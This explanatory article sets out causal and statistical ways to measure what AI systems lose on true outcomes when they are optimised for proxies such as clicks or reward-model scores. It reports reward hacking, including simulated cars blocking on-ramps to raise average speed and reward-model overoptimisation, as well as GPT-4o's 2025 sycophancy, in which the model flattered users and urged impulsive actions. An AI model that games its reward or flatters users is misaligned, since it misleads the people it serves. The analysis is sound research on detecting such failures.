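# Measuring what AI systems lose on outcomes they are not optimised for

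## What does it mean to say that an AI system sacrifices an outcome it does not measure?

Engineers usually tune an AI system to raise a number they can record, such as clicks on a social media feed or the ratings people give a chatbot's answers. They use the number as a proxy for an outcome that is harder to record, such as whether readers are glad of the time they spent or whether an answer was useful. Sometimes the tuning raises the number while that outcome gets worse, or improves by less than it could have, and people then say that the system sacrifices the outcome for the number. "Sacrifice" is a figure of speech, because the tuning maximises only the number and the system does not weigh the outcome against it. The loss can still be real, and causal statistics has fairly exact ways to define it.

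The proxy, written S, is the recorded quantity that engineers optimise a system to raise. The true outcome, written Y, is the quantity that people care about but the system is not optimised for. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each case, given the information available about that case.

Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with participants from seven platforms. For each user and post, a classifier estimates the probability of a click (pClick), and other classifiers do the same for likes, comments and other actions. The ranking formula is a weighted sum of these estimates, often with hundreds of extra terms. In a feed that used pClick alone, S would be clicks, Y might be whether users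 later thought the posts worth their time, and the policy would be the rule that orders the available posts for each user.

Clicks are a reasonable first proxy for what viewers value, because people mostly click on what interests them, but they also click on misleading thumbnails. According to one account, in *Agentic AI* (2026), watch time displaced clicks as a signal because rewarding high click rates favoured videos that did not deliver what their titles promised. When YouTube moved to a mix of clicks and watch time in 2012, it was replacing one proxy with another, since it is still disputed whether watch time tracks what viewers value in retrospect.

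For a chatbot, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to provide the proxy. They collect human judgements on pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit the reward model so that the preferred answer in a pair tends to score higher. They then tune the chatbot to write answers that score well. Here S is the score, Y is how much the answer helps the person who asked, and the policy is the chatbot itself, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a given prompt.

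In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal for an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests had generally looked good and that users in a small A/B test, which gave some people the new version and others the old, seemed to like the model, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI initially thought that several changes had combined to cause the shift and that the thumbs data had probably amplified it, but it did not estimate how much each change contributed.

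The episode also shows that a system is optimised for more than its training objective. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the terms in a ranking formula, the metrics that decide whether a change launches after an experiment of a week or two, and the goals that teams and whole companies pursue over longer periods. An outcome missing from the formula can still shape the product at a later stage. With GPT-4o, the launch test was little help because it relied on much the same evidence of immediate approval as the new reward signal.

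### Potential outcomes

To claim that a system lowered Y is to make a causal claim, and a causal claim compares two states of the world. Take one reader on one day. Let Y(1) be her satisfaction if she gets the click-ranked feed and Y(0) her satisfaction if she gets the same posts in order of date. These are her potential outcomes, and the treatment effect for her, reader *i*, is the difference:

τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

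She gets only one of the two feeds, so only one of the two numbers can be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. We can observe the child's test score after the programme they took, but not the score they would have got after the other.

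Showing our reader the other feed tomorrow does not quite solve the problem, because by then she will have already seen today's feed. Holland allows that such a before-and-after comparison works if we can assume that nothing relevant changes in between. That assumption is plausible for a light switch, but much less plausible for a person and a feed that learns from her clicks.

The usual way round is to give up on the individual and ask about an average. The average treatment effect over a population is

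ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over everyone. The second form is the useful one. Its two terms can come from different people, so an experimenter can give the click-ranked feed to a random half of users, give date order to the rest, and subtract one mean from the other.

An average can hide a lot. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average effect among cases that share the same recorded characteristics *x*, such as age or length of membership:

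τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Marketers separately arrived at nearly the same quantity, which they call uplift. It is the difference in purchases between customers who receive a promotion and similar customers who do not. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling* (Zhang, Li and Liu, 2021) sets out the assumptions under which the two quantities are equal, and a well-run randomised experiment satisfies most of them. Uplift here means the effect of an action on an outcome, not the help an AI gives someone attempting a dangerous task.

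One of those assumptions is built into the notation Yᵢ(1), which presumes that reader *i*'s outcome depends only on her own feed. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can fail even for a promotional email, since a customer may forward it to friends. The assumption is harder to defend for feeds, because people may change what they post in response to what ranking rewards. The long-running platform experiments that Cunningham and colleagues describe measured effects only on viewers, so their results omit any effect on producers or on viewers' peers.

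### A loss needs a baseline

Holland insists that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". A loss is likewise relative to an alternative. Take an invented example in which satisfaction runs from 0 to 100, half of a platform's users are newcomers and half are regulars, and the platform can show each group either posts in date order or a click-ranked feed.

| | Date order for all (no system) | Click-ranked for all (current system) | Click-ranked for newcomers only (best policy) |
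|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Regulars | 50 | 36 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 48 | 55 |

The CATE is +10 for newcomers and −14 for regulars, and the ATE is −2. Average satisfaction under the current system is therefore 2 points lower than with no system and 7 points lower than under the best policy. The first figure helps the platform decide whether to switch the ranking off, and the second shows how much better it could do with the feeds it already has. If the current system had replaced an older ranking that averaged 45, it would be a gain of 3 points over that ranking. A claim such as "the feed lowers its users' satisfaction" can therefore be checked only once someone names the baseline, which is the alternative the feed is compared with.

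Three measures of loss follow, and writers on the subject often run them together.

A *decline* is a drop in the true outcome from its level under the previous system. If the platform moved from date order to ranking by clicks, the decline is 2, but if it moved from the older ranking, there is no decline.

*Regret* against the best policy is 7 here, and it can never be negative. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) apply the idea to chatbots in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They define regret as the gap between the chosen policy and the one a developer would have picked had they known the real preferences. Surrogate regret is the same gap when the policy was chosen because it is best for the proxy.

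The *shortfall* is the gain indicated by the proxy minus the gain in the true outcome, with both on the same scale. Suppose the platform's past data suggested that the extra clicks were worth 6 points of satisfaction. If satisfaction fell by 2 points, the shortfall is 8. If it rose by 1, the shortfall is 5, even though satisfaction did not decline. The weakness of this measure is that, unlike decline and regret, it depends on somebody's choice of how much satisfaction a click is worth.

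*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a related quantity, the proxy gap, as the true value of a single answer minus its proxy score, whereas the shortfall concerns changes in averages. A reward model that overrates every answer by 3 points has a proxy gap of −3 on every answer but causes no shortfall, because the error cancels when one policy is compared with another.

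In a simulation, the experimenter defines the true outcome and can therefore measure how much of it is lost. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained policies on flawed rewards in several simulated settings. They count a quantity as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary "base" policy. This excludes quantities such as the negative of the true reward, which would also lower the true reward if maximised but which nobody would choose as a stand-in. They define reward hacking as a fall in true reward below that of the base policy, so the base policy serves as the earlier system in the comparison. In their traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short total commuting time. The policy trained on speed had autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps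 stood still.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulation, the size of the loss depends heavily on the baseline. The policy set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political damage caused by some decisions. On the true reward, where higher is better, the base policy scored −12.26, the policy trained on the proxy −29.57, and a policy trained directly on the true reward −2.65 (medians over five runs). The loss is therefore about 17 points against the base policy and about 27 against the policy trained on the true reward. In another variant, they penalised the policy for straying from the situations that the base policy normally reaches. This policy scored −10.24, which is better than the base policy, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. It still scored more than 7 points below the policy trained on the true reward. That comparison slightly favours the penalised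 policy, because the reported score is for the penalty strength that did best on the true reward.

Even the policy trained on the true reward only approximates the best policy. In a toy gridworld in the same paper, it scored 8.54, while one of the penalised policies scored 9.17. Nobody knows the best policy outside very small problems, so researchers usually measure regret against the best policy anyone has found.

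Formal work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, makes a similar distinction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when optimising the metric too far is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. Roughly, the weak form leaves a shortfall and the strong form ends in a decline. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, add a benign form, in which the metric stops correlating with the goal among the highest-scoring cases but the goal keeps rising. A correlation that fades under optimisation is therefore a reason to measure the true goal directly, but does not establish a loss.

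### Four meanings of "unmeasured"

People call an outcome unmeasured in four different situations: it is recorded but the system is not optimised for it, it is recorded for only some cases, it is recorded late, or it is never recorded. Data from a randomised experiment are enough to estimate an average loss when the outcome is recorded for everyone or for a random sample, although late records delay the estimate. They are not enough when the outcome is never recorded.

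Platforms typically record retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, but a click-based ranking formula leaves it out. Several platforms have kept a group of users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods and compared them with users on the ranked feed. This comparison estimates what ranking loses or gains relative to the chronological feed that the first group actually had. Estimating regret against a policy that nobody ran takes more work, starting with estimates of the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). Even when an outcome is recorded, the effect on it may be too small to detect. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes seldom move satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to pick up.

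Surveys are the standard example of an outcome recorded for only some cases. A platform asks "is this post worth your time?" about a small fraction of the posts it shows. If it chooses when to ask at random, and the people who answer resemble those who don't, the answers also represent the cases with no answer. Thumbs-up clicks aren't representative in this way, because users choose when to give them. Platforms also train models to predict the missing survey answers. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so predicted answers are a weak substitute for real ones.

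A longer test can reverse the conclusion of a shorter one. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking that left out some quality terms, such as the one against clickbait. After a month, those users were more active by most metrics, with impressions up by around 0.4%. After two years, they were less active than other users. A two-week launch test would very likely have favoured the worse ranking. Estimating the two-year effect sooner means inferring it from early signals, which requires assuming how those signals relate to the later outcome.

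The remaining case is an outcome that nobody records. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants to raise its users' utility but observes only their engagement. Some changes to the content raise engagement and make users happier, while others raise engagement and make them less happy. The platform cannot tell from a rise in engagement which kind of change it has made, and collecting more engagement data does not help. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much engagement Netflix's recommender generates compared with alternatives. The researchers avoided precise claims about consumer welfare because different mechanisms could produce the same choices but have different implications for welfare. Such claims would have required an assumption from outside the data about how engagement relates to welfare, and an assumption weak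 enough to be believable often narrows the answer only to a range.

An outcome can go unrecorded because a developer chose not to record it, not only because it is impossible to measure. Before the April update, OpenAI was researching related matters such as emotional reliance but had not made that research part of its deployment process. After withdrawing the update, it began adding sycophancy tests to that process, so sycophancy becomes a recorded outcome for later models.

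## Why would raising a proxy lower something else?

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the better-known version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Several quite different mechanisms fit either version.

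*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types. In the *regressional* type, the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so part of the top scorer's score comes from error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. In the *extremal* type, the proxy and the goal are correlated over the ordinary range but stop being correlated at the extreme values that optimisation reaches. In the *causal* type, they are correlated without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to score length, and padding an answer then raises its score without improving it. In the *adversarial* type, somebody games the proxy, as when a video maker writes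 a misleading title to get clicks.

The four types describe how a proxy fails, but not how large the loss is. Calculating that requires quantitative models, which researchers have developed for selection among options with imperfect scores, competition over limited resources, and incentives that misdirect effort.

### Selection on error

Let the proxy be the true value plus an independent error,

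S = Y + ε

where Y and ε are both standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A chatbot writes 100 answers to a prompt, and the system shows the user the one with the highest S. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. Because the two variances add, S has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Half of the variance in S comes from Y, and for normal variables the expected true value is the same fraction of the score:

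E[Y | S = s] = s × Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(ε)) = s/2

The winning answer is therefore worth about 1.77 on average, compared with 0 for an answer picked at random, so there is no decline. Someone who took the score at face value would expect a gain of 3.55 and get half of it, a shortfall of 1.77. A judge who could see Y would pick an answer worth 2.51, so regret is about 0.73.

*Embedded Agency* describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here the correction is to halve every score. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change which answer is chosen, because the same answer still has the highest score.

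The result also assumes a normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that the reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right and overrates the remaining one by 20 points because of a phrase it contains. The table gives the expected outcome when the system picks the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of answers.

| Answers compared | Normal error: winning score | Normal error: true value | Rare large error: true value |
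|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.50 |

As the system compares more answers, the true value of the one it picks keeps rising under normal error, although the shortfall widens, but under the rare large error the true value peaks and then falls. A batch of 100 answers usually contains no overrated one, so the system picks the best answer. A batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated answer, which wins whatever its quality. The reward model with the rare large error would still look safer beforehand, because its scores correlate with the true value at about 0.85 across all answers, compared with 0.71 under normal error.

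The small recovery in the last row happens because the search now finds about ten overrated answers and picks the best of them. A heavy-tailed error allows no such recovery. Its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so a wider search keeps finding larger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of options scoring above a threshold returns to the average across all options as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

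Independent error with a heavy enough tail can return Y to its average, but it cannot make selection worse than picking at random, because for any given error an option with a higher Y has a better chance of winning. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also notes that unlimited losses do not arise under its independence assumption. Stronger selection can still do worse than weaker selection. In the example above, comparing 1,000 answers instead of 100 lowers Y from 2.27 to 1.37, although both figures beat random choice.

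El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for when the harm begins if the proxy's errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. If the proxy and the goal have correlation ρ across all candidates, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9 that fraction is just under half, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are for a goal with an upper limit. When the goal also follows a power law, the harm can start much later. In one of their numerical examples, it began only when about one in four million candidates was selected, whereas the rule of thumb gives about one in 256.

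Developers who tune a model, instead of selecting among its answers, usually penalise it for moving far from the model they started with. They measure this distance by KL divergence, which is the average, over the tuned model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Kwa and colleagues prove that a heavy-tailed reward can make this penalty ineffective. If tuning raises the combined probability of all outputs whose reward exceeds a high threshold *t* to *c*/*t*, the average reward rises by at least about *c*. For any fixed *c*, however large, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. The model still gives its ordinary answers nearly all the time, so the average true value barely changes if the true value is light-tailed.

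Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 outputs from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed and one was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but don't prove them. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that optimising hard against small reward models lowers the true score, which would not happen if the error were light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the true value, but say a better search might still find heavy tails.

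Dependence can indeed do what independent error cannot. Let Y have variance *a*, the error variance *b*, and the two covariance *c*, all jointly normal. The expected true value is then the score multiplied by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

and Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the same coefficient for very high thresholds. It turns negative once *c* falls below −*a*, which can happen only if the error varies more than the true value does. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the best of 100 still scores 3.55 on average but is worth −0.89, a decline against random choice. Such a proxy already correlates negatively with Y among ordinary options, at −0.35, so a modest sample of true outcomes would expose it.

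For a proxy to look sound in ordinary cases and fail only at the top, its error must depend on the true value in a less regular way. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value Y is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when Y lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of Y and the error is light-tailed, but options that score above 1 are worth about 0.74 on average and options that score above 3 only about 0.34. Most of the options above 3 have a Y between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues say the average value approaches 0 as the threshold rises. With normal errors it actually approaches 1, the top of that range, but it still levels off there however strict the selection.

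El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the proxy's error has zero mean and fixed variance at every level of the true value Y, but a heavier tail the worse Y is. As the threshold for the proxy score rises, a growing share of the options above it are terrible, and their expected true value falls without limit. It falls slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the threshold, so the theorem doesn't show that a realistic amount of optimisation would produce a large loss.

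Their simulated recommender shows how a sharp loss could arise in practice. Users' tastes drift towards whatever the recommender has shown them, and the designers underestimate this drift when they test candidate algorithms. Across 100,000 candidates, the test score and the true satisfaction score correlated at 0.8. The best candidate had a true score of 56,539, but the candidate with the highest test score had a true score of 986. The researchers chose the simulation's parameters, so its numbers are no guide to real feeds. But a real test could fail for the same reason, since a fixed test cannot measure how a system changes the people who use it.

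### Competition for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a proxy that measures some of what matters without error and omits the rest. The harm in this model comes from scarce resources.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a state of the world as a list of attributes, each with a lower bound. True utility rises with every attribute, but so does a cost, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a limit. Increasing one attribute therefore leaves less room for the others. The system optimises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The paper's first theorem is that if this optimisation settles on a state, every ignored attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

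When a system maximises the proxy, every attribute the proxy ignores is at its lower bound. Suppose one of these attributes were still above its bound. Lowering it slightly would allow the system to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the old state did not maximise the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The best feasible state gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of those and 0 on the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Regret, the true utility lost, is therefore nearly 6, or about 30% of the attainable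 total.

The theorem applies only where the ignored attribute uses resources that could otherwise raise the proxy. A feed has a limited number of slots, so filling some with more diverse posts may well reduce ad revenue. But if the platform can replace a false post with a true one that draws as many clicks, it can keep the feed accurate without losing clicks, and the theorem gives no reason to expect accuracy to fall.

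Gains elsewhere might outweigh the loss from driving the ignored attributes to their minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which they cannot. For any utility level *u*, take the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least *u*, ignoring the attributes' lower bounds. Suppose this set is compact for every *u*, which roughly means that moving far enough in any one direction always leaves it. Then optimising any incomplete proxy can bring utility to or below any chosen level, provided some ignored attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary for this conclusion.

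The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is too weak, because the theorem only describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. He also argues that it is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a floor, although a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth makes the first objection with a small example. Happiness *x* and beauty *y* are both good, true utility is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below zero, and the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimising happiness alone leads to a state with no beauty and a utility of about 4.25. This is a decline of 1.75 if the starting state is (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small improvement if it is (2, 2), where utility is 4. The feasible set is compact in both cases, so compactness does not explain the difference.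 Regret, the shortfall from the best feasible utility of about 6.64, is about 2.4 in both cases.

Neth proposes replacing compactness with two conditions, which correspond closely to regret and decline. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state that maximises true utility keeps at least one ignored attribute above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then ends short of the best state, so regret is positive. *Actual Balance* holds if some ignored attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually causes a decline.

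These conditions fit the cases better, and they apply to utility functions with a floor. But Actual Balance assumes much of what it is meant to explain. If the proxy drives an attribute to its minimum, and every state with the attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one, it follows immediately that optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse. The condition does give a platform a definite question to investigate, which is whether users would be worse off with no diversity in the feed at all, whatever else they got in exchange. Neth also stresses that the results concern the long run and do not establish how quickly utility declines or whether it rises first.

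*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can include every attribute and still cause losses, because it can weigh the attributes wrongly. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states from which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the feasible states are bounded, each point on that frontier is the best point for some proxy that rises with every attribute. So if people place a low value on any point of the frontier, some proxy that includes every attribute leads there. The paper's example is a restaurant whose software optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The software will always use the budget efficiently, but with the wrong weights it may serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

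The theorem shows that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show how often training would produce one. With milder errors, the loss can be modest. Suppose the true value is 2*a* + *b*, the proxy is *a* + 2*b*, and *a*² + *b*² cannot exceed 100. The highest possible true value is 22.4, while maximising the proxy gives a true value of 17.9, so swapping the two weights loses 20% of the attainable value.

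### Distorted incentives

Economists have studied the same problem in pay. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, has a reason to spend less time teaching pupils to reason and more time practising for the test. The worker in their model puts in some effort even on a fixed salary, so a bonus for the measured task can draw effort away from the others. If the tasks compete for the same attention and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero, and a large one leaves the employer worse off than a fixed salary would.

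Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, turned the quality of a performance measure into a quantity. Leave chance aside and let a worker choose a vector of efforts **e**, one number per task. The true outcome responds as Y = **f** · **e** and the proxy as S = **g** · **e**, where **f** and **g** list how much a unit of effort on each task adds. Effort costs the worker ½‖**e**‖². A worker who earns a bonus of β per point of S chooses **e** = β**g**, which gives

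Y = β ‖**f**‖ ‖**g**‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between **f** and **g**. Subtracting the cost of effort and choosing the best β leaves a net value of ½‖**f**‖² cos² θ. A perfectly aligned measure would yield ½‖**f**‖², so the measure captures a fraction cos² θ of what was possible. At 60 degrees that is a quarter. At 90 degrees the bonus achieves nothing, and beyond 90 degrees any positive bonus lowers Y.

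The length of **g** does not affect the result, because the employer can offset it by changing the bonus. The result depends on how S and Y each respond to effort, not on the ordinary correlation between them, because two quantities can move together for other reasons, as answer length and answer quality do in the example from Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

The same geometry applies to training, at least for a small step. If engineers change a model's parameters in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the true outcome changes in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. That angle can widen past 90 degrees as training goes on, so the true outcome may improve at first and later get worse. The same reasoning applies more literally to the people who make content for a platform. The ranking formula acts as their pay scheme, so they may shift effort from research to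 headlines.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) examine whether any proxy is free of this danger in systems that act over many steps. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy and lower the expected true reward. They find that, over the set of all policies, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Cross and colleagues summarise this result by saying that essentially no pairs are unhackable.

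A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so two rewards can be compared by the angle between their vectors of weights. The result is so sweeping because even a one-degree angle means that some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. At one degree, though, most changes that raise the proxy also raise the true reward, and the best policy for the proxy may be nearly the best for the true reward. Hackability depends only on the pair of rewards and the set of policies, so it does not imply that training will find a change that lowers the true reward, or that the loss would be large. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is stricter because it requires the true reward to fall below that of a base policy. When there are only a few policies to choose from, an informative proxy can be perfectly safe.

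### What remains to be measured

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. The models support this. In the table above, the proxy with rare large errors correlated better with true value but had the worse outcome at 1,000 answers, and a sample of a few hundred answers might contain none of those errors. Maier and colleagues also argue that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. The mathematics doesn't establish this, since it yields harm under some assumptions about tails, dependence and scarcity, and steady gains under others. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested showed no clear sign of heavy tails.

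The remedies in this literature depend on observing the true outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer can reach the best state by repeatedly revising the proxy to cover the attributes to which true utility is currently most and least sensitive, while the system holds the others fixed. Neth replies that a designer who could measure all those sensitivities would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest policy of optimising until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This policy requires knowing only whether Y is rising or falling, but even that is unknown if nobody records the outcome.

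Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose testing a system against requirements that its developers held back from training. They imagine two driving models trained to imitate people. Model A predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than model B but handles rare hazards much worse. Because hazards are rare, A has the better average score. A separate test of hazards would reverse the ranking. They calculate how many held-back requirements, and how many examples of each, a developer needs to estimate the gap between performance on the training requirements and on the wider family of requirements. Their guarantee covers only the family the developer draws from. If that family contains no hazards, A will still look like the better driver, and measuring how many more collisions it causes will require collision data.

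## How much is lost as a language model is optimised harder against a reward model?

To see when tuning a chatbot starts to do harm, researchers need a true score at every stage, and collecting human judgements that often is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used a model in place of the human judges, and many later experiments have used the same method.

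The researchers treat the scores of a large reward model, the gold reward model, as the truth. A language model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and the gold model labels the better answer in each pair. The researchers then train another reward model, the proxy, on these labels, much as a developer would train one on human labels. They optimise the language model against the proxy and score its answers with both reward models along the way.

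During optimisation, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score usually rises and levels off, then in many runs falls. The shortfall is the difference between the gain in the proxy score and the gain in the gold score. Overoptimisation begins when the gold score peaks, but the model is worse than the one it started from only if the gold score later drops below its starting value.

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that tuned models on human preferences. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they held back a tenth of these for testing. In one example, a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small proxy scored the answers. Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold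 score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a sentence about a tornado highest. That sentence had nearly four times the proxy score of "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34.

### KL divergence as a measure of optimisation

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers and leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. They plotted both using the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

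For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking answers by their proxy scores. Let *u* be the share of possible answers that a given answer beats on the proxy, so that *u* is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random answer. The best of *n* answers falls below rank *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the probability density at rank *u* by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers, or log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For the best of *n*, E[log u] is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

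The formula gives a divergence of 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Its derivation assumes that no two answers tie. If a model gives the same answer to a prompt every time, choosing among 100 copies changes nothing and the true divergence is zero. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the formula as an upper limit on the divergence in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.

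KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, because each training step starts from the model produced by the previous step. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues also point out that a change unrelated to the reward increases the divergence without affecting the gold score or the reward model's score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

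In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model lost accuracy while its logged KL divergence was still very small. Between training steps 15 and 45, the divergence rose from about 0.001 to 0.007 and so did the proxy reward, but accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Some training software logs the divergence per token (roughly, per word) rather than per answer, so these values may not be comparable with Gao's. Either way, a KL limit that was safe in one project is a poor guide to what is safe in another.

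### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found simpler patterns when they used the square root of the KL divergence, *d*. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, the average gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient *a* sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly it curves downward. Both depend on the proxy, and the values for one method don't apply to the other.

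Take best-of-n with the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, and suppose for simplicity that the proxy score rises by exactly *d*. (Real proxy scores rose roughly in a straight line, but Gao and colleagues could not fit them well.)

| Samples | KL | d | Proxy score | Gold score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
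| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 2.50 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The gold score peaks at d = a/2b, here 2, and falls back to its starting value at d = a/b, here 4. The score changes little near the peak, and 10 samples give 83% of the best attainable gain. Reaching d = 4 would take about 24 million answers per prompt, which nobody is likely to draw, so with this proxy too much best-of-n sampling would waste effort but not leave users worse off than with the original model. A worse proxy could leave them worse off, because with b = 0.5 the gain peaks at about 6 samples, is half as large, and is gone at 147 samples.

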